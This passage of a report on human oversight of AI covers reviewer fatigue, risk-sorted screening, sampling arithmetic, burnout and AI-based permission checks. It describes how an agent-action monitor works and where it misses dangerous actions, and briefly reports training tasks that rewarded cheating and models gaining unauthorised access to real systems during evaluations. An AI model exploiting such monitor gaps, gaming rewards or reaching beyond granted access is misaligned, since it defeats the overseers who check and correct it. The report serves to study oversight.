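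Merged approvals also tend to become too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule, which lets the agent run certain commands without asking again. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A user who wanted to stop approving harmless tests may therefore have allowed far more than tests.

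Asking people to approve a whole plan may work better than asking them to approve each action. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but the difference could also arise because a plan contains more to disagree with and most single commands are harmless. Approving one plan can replace dozens of requests, but it does not protect the user if the agent later departs from the plan.

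### Sorting cases by risk

Using software to sort cases by risk gives reviewers more time for the cases most likely to contain errors. This can improve safety, because too many harmless cases can take up the attention reviewers need for dangerous ones. However, it also introduces a new kind of error, in which the software sorts a dangerous case into the low-risk group.

The strongest evidence on sorting comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8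 or more.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that breast cancer screening with AI required 44.2 per cent fewer readings by radiologists than screening without it. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group screened without AI, with no significant increase in false alarms.

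The last row of the table shows the trial's main outcome, *interval cancers*, using counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. These cancers appear after a clear screening result, so counting them is the closest available measure of what the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is within the 20 per cent increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate, so the AI-supported method passed, but the result does not establish that it reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI did find a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8.

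Some of the additional cancers may not have needed treatment. The AI group had 68 *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, compared with 45 in the other group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses. The trial also tested the sorting, the visible scores and the marks together, so its results don't show how much the sorting contributed. It used one AI system, and mostly experienced radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the scans.

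In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that the 7 per cent of scans with a score of 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 contained six of the cancers. Leaving those scans unread would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed at least six cancers. A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it supports using one reader instead of two for low-risk cases, but not leaving those cases unread.

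MASAI is also a poor guide to sorting the work of AI agents, because the researchers could find out which scans had been misread. Tissue samples confirmed the cancers that radiologists suspected, and many of those they missed came to light within two years. If the insurer's system wrongly refuses a claim without flagging it, and the claimant does not appeal, nobody records an error. The low-risk group can then look safe because nobody checks it. The trial also tested one version of the software on one task, while an agent may do hundreds of tasks on a model that its supplier keeps updating.

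### Checking a sample of low-risk decisions

Random checks can partly replace the missing outcomes. Nobody at the insurer currently looks at 1,488 of the system's 1,600 daily decisions. If the two reviewers also checked 20 of these at random each day, their daily total would rise from 112 cases to 132. This would take 13.2 of their 16 hours, raising utilisation from 70 to 82.5 per cent. If the sampled decisions joined the main queue, the average wait would rise from six minutes to about 13, so reviewers should leave them for quiet moments.

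If a fault affects a share p of unflagged decisions, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is:

> chance of at least one faulty decision = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 per cent gives the sample size:

> n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Share of decisions affected | Decisions to check | Working days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 |
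| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,498 |

The reviewer needs three weeks (15 working days) to be reasonably certain of seeing a fault that affects one decision in 100, and about 150 working days, or more than half a year, for one that affects one in 1,000. These figures assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises 80 per cent, she needs 19 days instead of 15 for the more common fault. After 299 correct decisions, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below 1 per cent.

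While the insurer waits, the faulty decisions take effect. A 1 per cent fault produces about 15 faulty decisions a day for 15 days, and a 0.1 per cent fault produces about 1.5 a day for 150 days, so the total is roughly 220 in both cases. At £60 each, they would cost about £13,000, which an insurer might accept, but if each sends £80,000 to a fraudster, the loss is nearly £18 million.

Random sampling therefore suits faults that an organisation can tolerate a couple of hundred times. For rare, severe faults, the organisation has to block the action or have people review every case of that type. Increasing the sample to 40 decisions a day would halve the delay, but it would also raise the two reviewers' utilisation to 95 per cent.

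The insurer can find some rare faults sooner by choosing where to look. Suppose a fault affects 0.1 per cent of all unflagged decisions, but occurs only in claims with hospital invoices, which make up a tenth of those decisions. The fault then affects 1 per cent of hospital claims, and reviewing 20 of them a day would reveal it in 15 days. Reviewing only hospital claims would miss a fault in car claims, so part of the sample should still be drawn at random from all unflagged decisions.

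### Using another AI for a first pass

A second AI model can check every case and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this approach. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests according to Anthropic's first account, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 account. In a more direct test of how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than developers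 would be, because they were working in a test environment and their own files were not at risk.

Anthropic now uses this check in place of most of the requests, in a setting called auto mode. Harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead immediately. A fast filter checks riskier actions, and a slower model rechecks those it flags. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones. The second step reduced this to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

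When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If no user is present, the session ends.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team subscribers. In support, it cites data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own setting and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

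The comparison with inattentive users does not apply to a team that reviews carefully. Suppose 11 of the insurer's 112 flagged claims contain an error and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, missing about two a day. An AI check that also catches 80 per cent, and objects to 10 per cent of the correct claims, would leave the reviewers with 19 claims and save them more than nine hours. But about four errors a day would get through, because the AI check would miss two and the reviewers would miss nearly two of the nine that reached them. Even if the reviewers used the spare time to catch all nine, the two missed by the AI check would still get through, as many as without the check.

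An organisation can avoid this loss by having the AI check cases after people do. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans that the AI flagged as risky went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them, and the researchers found this better than conventional reading. This adds work instead of saving it, but the AI cannot prevent a case from reaching a person.

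### Errors that AI reviewers share with the systems they check

An AI reviewer may overlook the same errors as the system it checks, especially if both come from the same developer. Naito objects more generally that an AI check is fallible and needs checking too. He argues that a person who relies on an untested check certifies work that nobody has reviewed. He offers no data, but his argument gives organisations a good reason to measure what their AI reviewer misses.

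Anthropic's own analysis suggests that the problem is real. In most of the missed cases it examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the change's history. The agent and the check were both Claude models, and both treated a vague request as permission, which looks like a shared blind spot. However, a model from another developer might have made the same mistake, and Anthropic does not report having tried one.

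Anthropic keeps the check partly independent by hiding the agent's explanations from it, so that they cannot sway it towards approving something. In tests, the check performed worse when it was given those explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Testing by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also helped improve the check. It initially missed 12 per cent of the artificial attacks that Apollo wrote, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

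AI checks and human reviewers can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI check let through 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six (5 per cent) of these, compared with 15 per cent of those the AI blocked. The testers were less useful where the check failed, but they rejected so few commands overall that they would have been a weak second safeguard anyway.

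*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* makes a similar comparison in breast screening, using two versions of the same software on Norwegian scans. The older version gave its highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure stayed at about 45 per cent. The update therefore improved the software mainly on cancers that people were already finding. Some interval cancers are invisible at the time of the scan, so the gap overstates how often the software and the radiologists miss the same detectable cancers. It is also encouraging that the software rated nearly half of the interval cancers as high-risk.

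The insurer can test the AI reviewer on errors that its claims system has made, try a model from a different developer, and include in the daily sample claims that the AI reviewer cleared. People should judge that sample without seeing the AI's verdict. Sánchez cites experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### Capping what enters the queue

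If AI output keeps growing, a filter only postpones the overload, as hiring does. Naito calculates that if output grows 30 per cent a year, permanently removing 95 per cent of the work delays the overload by 11.4 years. A cap on what enters the queue stops the growth. Naito's example is the research archive arXiv, which in 2026 limited each person to two submissions a month. People can respond to such a limit by submitting longer documents, so the insurer should set its cap in minutes of review rather than number of claims.

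In 2019 the curl project, whose small team maintains a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying rewards for reports of security flaws. For several years, more than 15 per cent of the reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent as people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, each of which took time to disprove. The project tried several other remedies before it used a cap.

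Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, first asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a Linux news site, they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg then banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. He also shamed some of them publicly, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. The number of reports fell substantially, but curl had changed its reporting platform at the same time, which may also have discouraged people.

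The relief did not last. Stenberg's *The pressure* describes more than one report a day in the first half of 2026, about twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were detailed and much better than before. The share that identified real flaws returned to about 15 or 16 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*, and almost every report showed signs of AI assistance. Discouraging bad reports could no longer solve the problem, because the team now had more good ones than it could comfortably handle. Checking the reports and fixing the flaws took up nearly all of Stenberg's working days.

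Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports in July. The team expected a flood of reports when it reopened on 3 August, but only seven arrived in the first week, one of them describing a real flaw of low severity (Stenberg's weekly update, 8 August 2026). This was about the same daily rate as before the break. It is unclear whether people had lost interest, reported their findings elsewhere or were still waiting. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The team paused its assessments again shortly before a release in September (Stenberg's update, 5 September 2026).

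Closing the queue may leave a real flaw unfixed for another month, and an attacker using the same AI tools could find it in the meantime. That risk was tolerable for curl, which had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023. A hospital could not close its queue for a month without making an exception for urgent cases and keeping someone on duty to decide which cases are urgent.

Stenberg also had no control over the people sending reports, whereas an organisation that runs its own agents can slow them down. If an agent produces software changes faster than two developers can read them, the organisation can stop it from starting a new change until they have reviewed the last one. The agent is then idle for part of the day, which delays some useful work.

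## Preventing burnout and keeping reviewers

A month's break from the queue, like the one the curl team took, lets reviewers recover but doesn't change the job they return to. If that job wears them out, a team of two or three can lose its only expert, and finding a replacement takes months.

### How burnout differs from a tiring shift

A reviewer who is tired after reading claims for six hours usually recovers with a night's sleep, but burnout develops over months of stress at work, and a free weekend does not end it. *Associations of physician burnout with career engagement and quality of patient care* (Hodkinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes people with burnout as emotionally exhausted. They also become cynical about the job or detached from the people it affects, which psychologists call *depersonalisation*, and feel that they achieve little.

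Researchers usually measure burnout with a questionnaire, most commonly the 22-item Maslach Burnout Inventory, though shorter versions exist. *Associations between burnout and career disengagement factors among general practitioners* used one question about exhaustion and one about depersonalisation, or feeling detached. Of the 351 English family doctors who answered, 22.5 per cent felt exhausted weekly and 27.4 per cent felt detached.

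Published burnout rates vary too much to serve as a benchmark. Hodkinson and colleagues cite a review of 43 studies in poorer countries in which the share of doctors with burnout ranged from 2.5 to 87.9 per cent. Some of that variation may be real, but some probably comes from differences in questionnaires and cut-off scores. An insurer would learn more by asking its own reviewers the same two questions every few months.

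In a team of three or fewer, answers to a burnout questionnaire aren't anonymous. Reviewers have good reason to say they are fine if their answers could affect their appraisals, so someone outside their line of management, such as an occupational health nurse, should ask the questions and keep the answers out of the appraisals.

### What wears reviewers out

Overwork is the best-documented cause of burnout. *Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety*, a review of 21 studies, links burnout among doctors and nurses to heavy workloads, long hours and poor working relationships. *Predicting nurse burnout* also links it to weak support from supervisors. A cap on daily cases limits reviewers' workload, but other strains of the job do not depend on the number of cases.

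Being on call is one cause of burnout. A sole reviewer who answers alerts at night can't travel or switch off her phone, even in a week when nothing happens. If two people take turns, each is on call for 26 weeks a year. With four people, it is 13 weeks each, the limit Google sets for its engineers.

Another cause of burnout is responsibility without authority. Osei, the council's data analyst, is the named reviewer for a website chatbot that only the supplier can switch off. If it starts giving tenants wrong advice at six on a Friday, she can see the problem but can only leave the supplier a message.

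Being blamed for rare misses strains even good reviewers. Suppose the insurer has three reviewers, who each see 37 claims a day. If one claim in ten contains an error and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of them, she misses about 75 errors in 200 working days. If one missed error in 50 leads to a complaint, she can expect one or two complaints a year. A manager who treats each complaint as misconduct will soon have disciplined the whole team. Reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting more correct claims or by leaving the job.

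### Burnout among security analysts and content moderators

Security analysts have the job most like reviewing an AI system's alerts. In security operations centres, automated tools flag possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and analysts decide which ones are real. *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout* (Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues, 2015) describes six months of fieldwork in one company's centre. The researchers then checked their explanation of burnout against field notes from a university's centre, and it fitted those too. In related fieldwork, seven computer science students learned observation techniques from an anthropologist and took jobs as analysts at five centres.

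The researchers traced burnout to a cycle linking analysts' skills, freedom to act, chances to solve new problems, and professional growth. Microsoft, which uses the model in its advice to security teams, notes that creativity suffers when tasks vary little. At the insurer, the cycle might begin when a manager who doesn't yet trust a new reviewer gives her a checklist and the simplest claims. She meets nothing new, so she learns little, and a year later the manager still has no reason to trust her with more.

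Promoting reviewers may not break this cycle on its own. Sundaramurthy and colleagues found that the remedies managers had tried, including career progression, dealt only with the symptoms. But the study explains how burnout arises in a few centres and does not measure how much each factor contributes.

Surveys suggest that burnout is widespread in cybersecurity. According to *Before the Vicious Cycle Starts* (Thimmaraju, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), 71 per cent of practitioners report burnout and 24 per cent plan to leave the field. According to *A Roadmap to Address Burnout in the Cybersecurity Profession* (2025), nearly 46 per cent of security leaders are thinking of leaving their roles. Exhausted people may be more willing to answer a survey on burnout, so the true shares could be lower. Security analysts also face attackers who are trying to deceive them, which most AI reviewers do not.

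Some reviewers have to look at disturbing material. In 2024 a Kenyan doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts, including images of killings and sexual abuse. He made the diagnoses for a lawsuit against Facebook's owner, Meta, and the contractor that employed the moderators, so they are weak evidence of how common the disorder is among moderators in general. In the same year, Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators and found more psychological distress among those who saw distressing content more often, and less among those with supportive colleagues.

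Most AI reviewers read invoices or code and don't see traumatic material, but those who review an image generator or a chatbot used by people in crisis might. Trauma is different from burnout, and a lighter workload or a promotion won't treat it. Reviewers exposed to traumatic material need access to clinical care and a say in how much of it they see.

### Do burned-out people make more mistakes?

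The largest body of evidence concerns doctors. Hodkinson and colleagues combined 170 studies of 239,246 doctors and compared those with and without burnout.

| Outcome | Odds ratio for doctors with burnout | 95% confidence interval | Range likely in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement in a patient safety incident | 2.04 | 1.69 to 2.45 | 0.71 to 5.81 |
| Intention to leave the job | 3.10 | 2.30 to 4.17 | 0.71 to 13.56 |

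Odds are the number of people who want to leave divided by the number who do not, so an odds ratio of 3.10 does not mean that three times as many want to leave. If 20 per cent of doctors without burnout intend to leave, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3.10 gives odds of 0.775 for doctors with burnout, which means that 44 per cent of them intend to leave, a little more than twice the share. Similarly, if 10 per cent of doctors without burnout have had a safety incident, the odds ratio of 2.04 implies that about 18 per cent of those with burnout have had one.

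The table's last column shows how much the studies disagree. A new study could plausibly find a ratio below 1, which would mean fewer incidents among doctors with burnout. Small studies with striking results also seem to have been more likely to be published, which would inflate the averages.

A more serious problem is that doctors reported their own mistakes in 31 of the 39 studies of safety incidents. A doctor with burnout may judge herself more harshly, or remember her mistakes more readily, without having made more of them. *Effect of burnout among physicians on observed adverse patient outcomes* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found no significant link between burnout and incidents recorded in health systems, and another review in which none of five studies found a link with observed clinical outcomes. *Healthcare workers' sustainable employability in relation to quality of care*,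 which summarises other reviews, describes two that found more errors when staff reported them but not when researchers checked patients' charts.

The results for nurses, from 85 studies of 288,581 nurses in 32 countries, have a similar pattern. Differences are given in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. Nurses with more burnout reported a worse safety climate (0.68) and more care left undone (0.58). The differences were smaller for adverse events (0.42), medication errors (0.30), infections (0.20) and patient falls (0.12). Burnout had no significant link with pressure ulcers or death rates. In general, the link was strongest for outcomes that depend most on a nurse's own judgment.

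The direction of causation is also uncertain. Of the 170 studies of doctors, 150 measured burnout and its supposed effects at the same time. Hodkinson and colleagues point out that harming a patient can cause burnout, and that badly run hospitals may cause both burnout and incidents. An AI reviewer who has let through a serious error may need support before retraining.

The evidence linking burnout to wanting to leave is more reliable, because only doctors themselves know what they intend. Exhaustion predicted intention to leave better than depersonalisation did, with odds ratios of 2.81 and 1.82 respectively. However, many people who intend to leave stay, so these figures overstate how many jobs fall vacant. Burnout scores are still a reasonable early warning of resignations on an AI review team, but employers have to test directly whether burned-out reviewers catch fewer errors.

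### A survey of people who oversee AI

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 employees of large US companies, conducted for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. It defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Some respondents described a buzzing feeling or a fog that forced them to leave their desks.

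People whose AI work needed a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload. According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, people with "brain fry" reported 39 per cent more major errors than those without it, and 34 per cent of them intended to quit, compared with 25 per cent of the others.

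These results are less solid than they look. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of AI users said they had "ever" experienced brain fry, so a single episode counted. That is at most about 208 people, so the nine-point difference in intention to quit could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points. Nobody checked the errors people reported. The survey took place at one point in time, so people who already disliked their jobs may have found AI more tiring. Axios adds that those most at risk were early adopters whom others saw as high performers, and such people may be more willing to quit because they can easily find other work. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI.

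In the survey, people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15 per cent lower, which complicates the idea that AI causes burnout. The Decoder explains this by distinguishing emotional exhaustion, which AI may relieve, from cognitive exhaustion, which it may cause. At the insurer, software that settles the easy claims spares reviewers some drudgery but leaves them with only hard decisions all day.

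Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, followed a US technology company of about 200 people for eight months. According to Rogelberg's summary in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (2026), AI tools increased employees' workloads and weakened the boundary between work and free time, which led to more burnout. Following people over time gives better evidence than surveying them once, but the study covered only one company, and its staff used AI for their own work as well as checking its output.

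### How one departure leads to the next

Suppose three of the insurer's reviewers share its 112 daily claims, with a cap of 45 each, and one resigns. Each claim takes six minutes, and each reviewer has 6.4 productive hours a day. The table ignores absences.

| Reviewers left | Claims each per day | Hours of review each | Share of productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 | 3.7 | 58% |
| 2 | 56 | 5.6 | 88% |
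| 1 | 112 | 11.2 | 175% |

The two reviewers who stay are each 11 claims over the cap. If recruiting takes three months and training another three, they remain over it for about 125 working days. Training also adds to their load at first. If one of them spends an hour a day teaching the new reviewer, the two have 11.8 hours left for 11.2 hours of claims, a utilisation of 95 per cent.

In the insurer's hypothetical test results, reviewers caught 88 per cent of known errors at 45 claims a day and 70 per cent at 60. On that basis, a team of three would catch about 89 per cent of errors and a team of two about 75 per cent. With 11 errors among each day's claims, the team would miss roughly 190 more errors than usual because of the vacancy before the replacement could work alone.

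It also makes a second resignation more likely. If q is the chance that a given reviewer leaves in any one month, n the number who remain and t the months until a replacement can work alone, then:

> chance of another departure = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

With two reviewers remaining, the results are:

| Monthly chance that each one leaves | Replacement ready in 3 months | Replacement ready in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
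| 1.5% | 9% | 17% |
| 3% | 17% | 31% |

If the extra work doubles each reviewer's chance of leaving from 1.5 to 3 per cent a month, the risk of losing a second person during a six-month vacancy rises from 17 to 31 per cent. Filling the vacancy in three months brings the risk back to 17 per cent. The doubling is an assumption, because the surveys of doctors and AI users measured intentions to leave rather than actual departures.

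After a second resignation, the last reviewer could handle 64 claims a day if she worked flat out, or 45 under the cap. She would also be the only person able to train two newcomers. The insurer would have to slow the AI system down, because she could not clear 112 claims however hard she worked.

When expert reviewers leave, review quality can fall without the queue getting longer. In the organisations that Tate and Yang spoke with, expert reviewers had burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover. Tate and Yang warn that junior replacements tend to trust AI output and sign it off quickly. A manager who watched only the queue might conclude that the team had improved. This evidence is anecdotal, but the mechanism is believable because a new reviewer does not yet know which plausible answers are wrong.

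In 2022, the sole maintainer of xz, a free program that much of the internet relies on, told users that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He gradually handed control to a helpful volunteer, who was found in 2024 to have hidden malicious code in the program.

Some people leave because they disagree with how their employer treats safety, as former xAI employees said of their colleagues, and a lighter workload would not have kept them.

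### How reviewers lose skill

Reviewers who stay for years can still become worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators of a reliable machine get so little practice that they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A claims expert who approves the software's decisions gradually stops settling claims herself, and new staff may never learn to settle them.

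The best-known evidence comes from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The doctors used it in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

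Critics raised reasonable doubts about the cause. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The patients may have differed too. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients even with AI's help. If lost skill were the only cause, we might expect the AI to have made up for it. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised over thousands of examinations, although it may be long enough to develop a habit of waiting for the software to mark something.

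Endoscopists perform the examination themselves, so the study does not directly show what happens to people who review AI decisions. It is most relevant to organisations that plan to go back to manual work in an emergency. The insurer's plan to pause its payment agent, for example, works only if someone there can still settle a claim without it.

Others argue that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives the user a page to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise a plan already under way. This difference is real, but their evidence for lasting harm is mostly self-reports and early laboratory findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Nobody has followed a group of AI reviewers for several years to see whether their catch rate falls.

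Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which is a sensible precaution anyway. If each of the insurer's three reviewers spent a tenth of her time settling claims from scratch, the team's utilisation would rise from 58 to 65 per cent. A team of two would go from 88 to 97 per cent and would probably drop the practice within weeks.

### What helps people stay

In trials on doctors, changes to the job reduced burnout more than training for individuals did. Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 controlled studies of ways to reduce doctors' burnout and found an average reduction of 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Changes made by employers, such as different shift patterns or lighter workloads, reduced burnout by 0.45 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for measures aimed at individual doctors, such as mindfulness training. Panagioti is also an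 author of the review by Hodkinson and colleagues, which recommends changes by employers, so the two papers are not fully independent. The trials measured burnout and did not establish that fewer doctors left or that patients were safer.

For the insurer, a lighter workload means having enough staff to keep to the cap, even when someone is away. If it can afford only one of a wellbeing course and a part-time deputy, these results favour the deputy.

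*Protected time* is time when reviewers receive no cases. The Berkeley researchers suggest doing AI-related work in set blocks and pausing before a difficult decision. The insurer could send claims to its reviewers from nine to twelve and from one to three, and leave the rest of the day for practice, training and phone calls to hospitals. Claims that arrived outside those hours would wait, so this works only for decisions that can be delayed. No trial has tested the arrangement on people who review AI decisions.

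*Rotation* into different work can relieve boredom and limit exposure to disturbing images. It might interrupt the cycle that Sundaramurthy and colleagues found, but its effect on burnout is also untested. For example, a reviewer could spend one week in four finding out why the same errors keep returning and working with the software team to remove them. She would learn more about the system, have a concrete result to show for her work, and see fewer identical claims afterwards.

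Giving reviewers the authority to stop a system takes few resources. *Influence of Burnout on Patient Safety* links good safety practice with well-organised work that gives staff autonomy, although it does not isolate autonomy as the cause. The council could require its chatbot supplier to provide a switch that lets Osei pause the chatbot. It should also promise not to penalise her for an unnecessary pause, because she may not use the switch if she is afraid of the consequences.

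A *career path* needs real changes in the work at each step. At the insurer, a senior reviewer might train deputies, decide disputed claims, have the power to demand corrections to the software, and earn as much as a senior claims manager. A bonus based on the number of claims cleared gives reviewers a reason to ignore their doubts. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, and keeping review separate from anyone who benefits when the AI's work is approved.

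Trained deputies do the most to stop one resignation from leading to others. If a deputy can start the day after a reviewer resigns, the remaining reviewers stay at 37 claims each and have no new reason to leave. However, the deputy's own team loses her until the replacement reviewer is ready, so her manager has to agree to this before anyone resigns.

Support from managers may also help. Rogelberg reports that brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support on AI tools. In the same survey, fatigue scores were 28 per cent lower among people whose organisations valued work–life balance. Neither result comes from a trial, and these organisations probably differ from others in many other ways that could explain the results.

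Employers can look for strain without a questionnaire. *Burnout Among Italian Nurses* recommends tracking burnout alongside staffing levels, turnover and safety. In a team of three, one resignation is 33 per cent turnover, so percentages mean little. Employers can learn more from unused leave, late finishes and days above the cap, and from asking each reviewer every few months what would make them leave.

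Closer monitoring has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs of fading attention, such as faster reviews with no change in the approval rate, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against staff. People also adapt to what their employer measures. A reviewer who knows that quick approvals count against her can leave a claim open on her screen without reading it.

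### Moving staff from other teams

An organisation that cannot hire quickly can move people it already employs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy as part of an effort, begun in April 2026, to strengthen its defences. Some researchers also switched from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

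Two features of this move would suit a much smaller organisation. Product teams paused most new features, so the engineers did not have to do two jobs at once. The engineers returned when the work met its exit criteria, rather than on a fixed date.

Most of the results Anthropic lists are technical, such as blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts with access to sensitive data. Engineers can do this kind of work soon after they arrive. The company says much less about whether the engineers relieved the people who review its AI systems.

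Anthropic was also short of review capacity around the same time. Its models learn partly by practising on automatically scored tasks, and some of these tasks rewarded cheating. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks, and a person had to decide on each one. By spring, the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems.

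Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer than necessary. Anthropic does not say who these reviewers were or how busy they were. It responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning and working more closely with the tasks' owners. More staff would have shortened the queue, but they would have made the same mistake if they could not tell a real fault from a false alarm.

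Redeployed staff also go where managers already see a risk. Anthropic acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during those evaluations, in the incidents it disclosed in July.

The insurer could use the same approach after a resignation, provided it matched people to the work. A claims handler already knows the policies and might need only a few weeks to learn how the software fails. A software engineer cannot judge whether a claim is valid, but she might fix the fault that makes the system misread one hospital's invoices. If that fault accounts for 20 of the 112 daily claims, fixing it would reduce the load on the two remaining reviewers from 56 claims each to 46, one above the cap. A call-centre employee with no claims experience could save the reviewers time by phoning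 hospitals for missing documents. None of the three would replace the reviewer who left, so the insurer would still have to start recruiting on the day she resigns.

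## Testing whether the review still catches errors

After a reviewer resigns, the remaining reviewers may start to miss more errors. This is harder to notice than the resignation, because the log still has a human decision for every claim.

### Why a record of approvals proves little

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it for medical reasons. In 2023 the US news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. Cigna's software, PXDX, compared each diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and flagged mismatches. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, with doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds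 on each.

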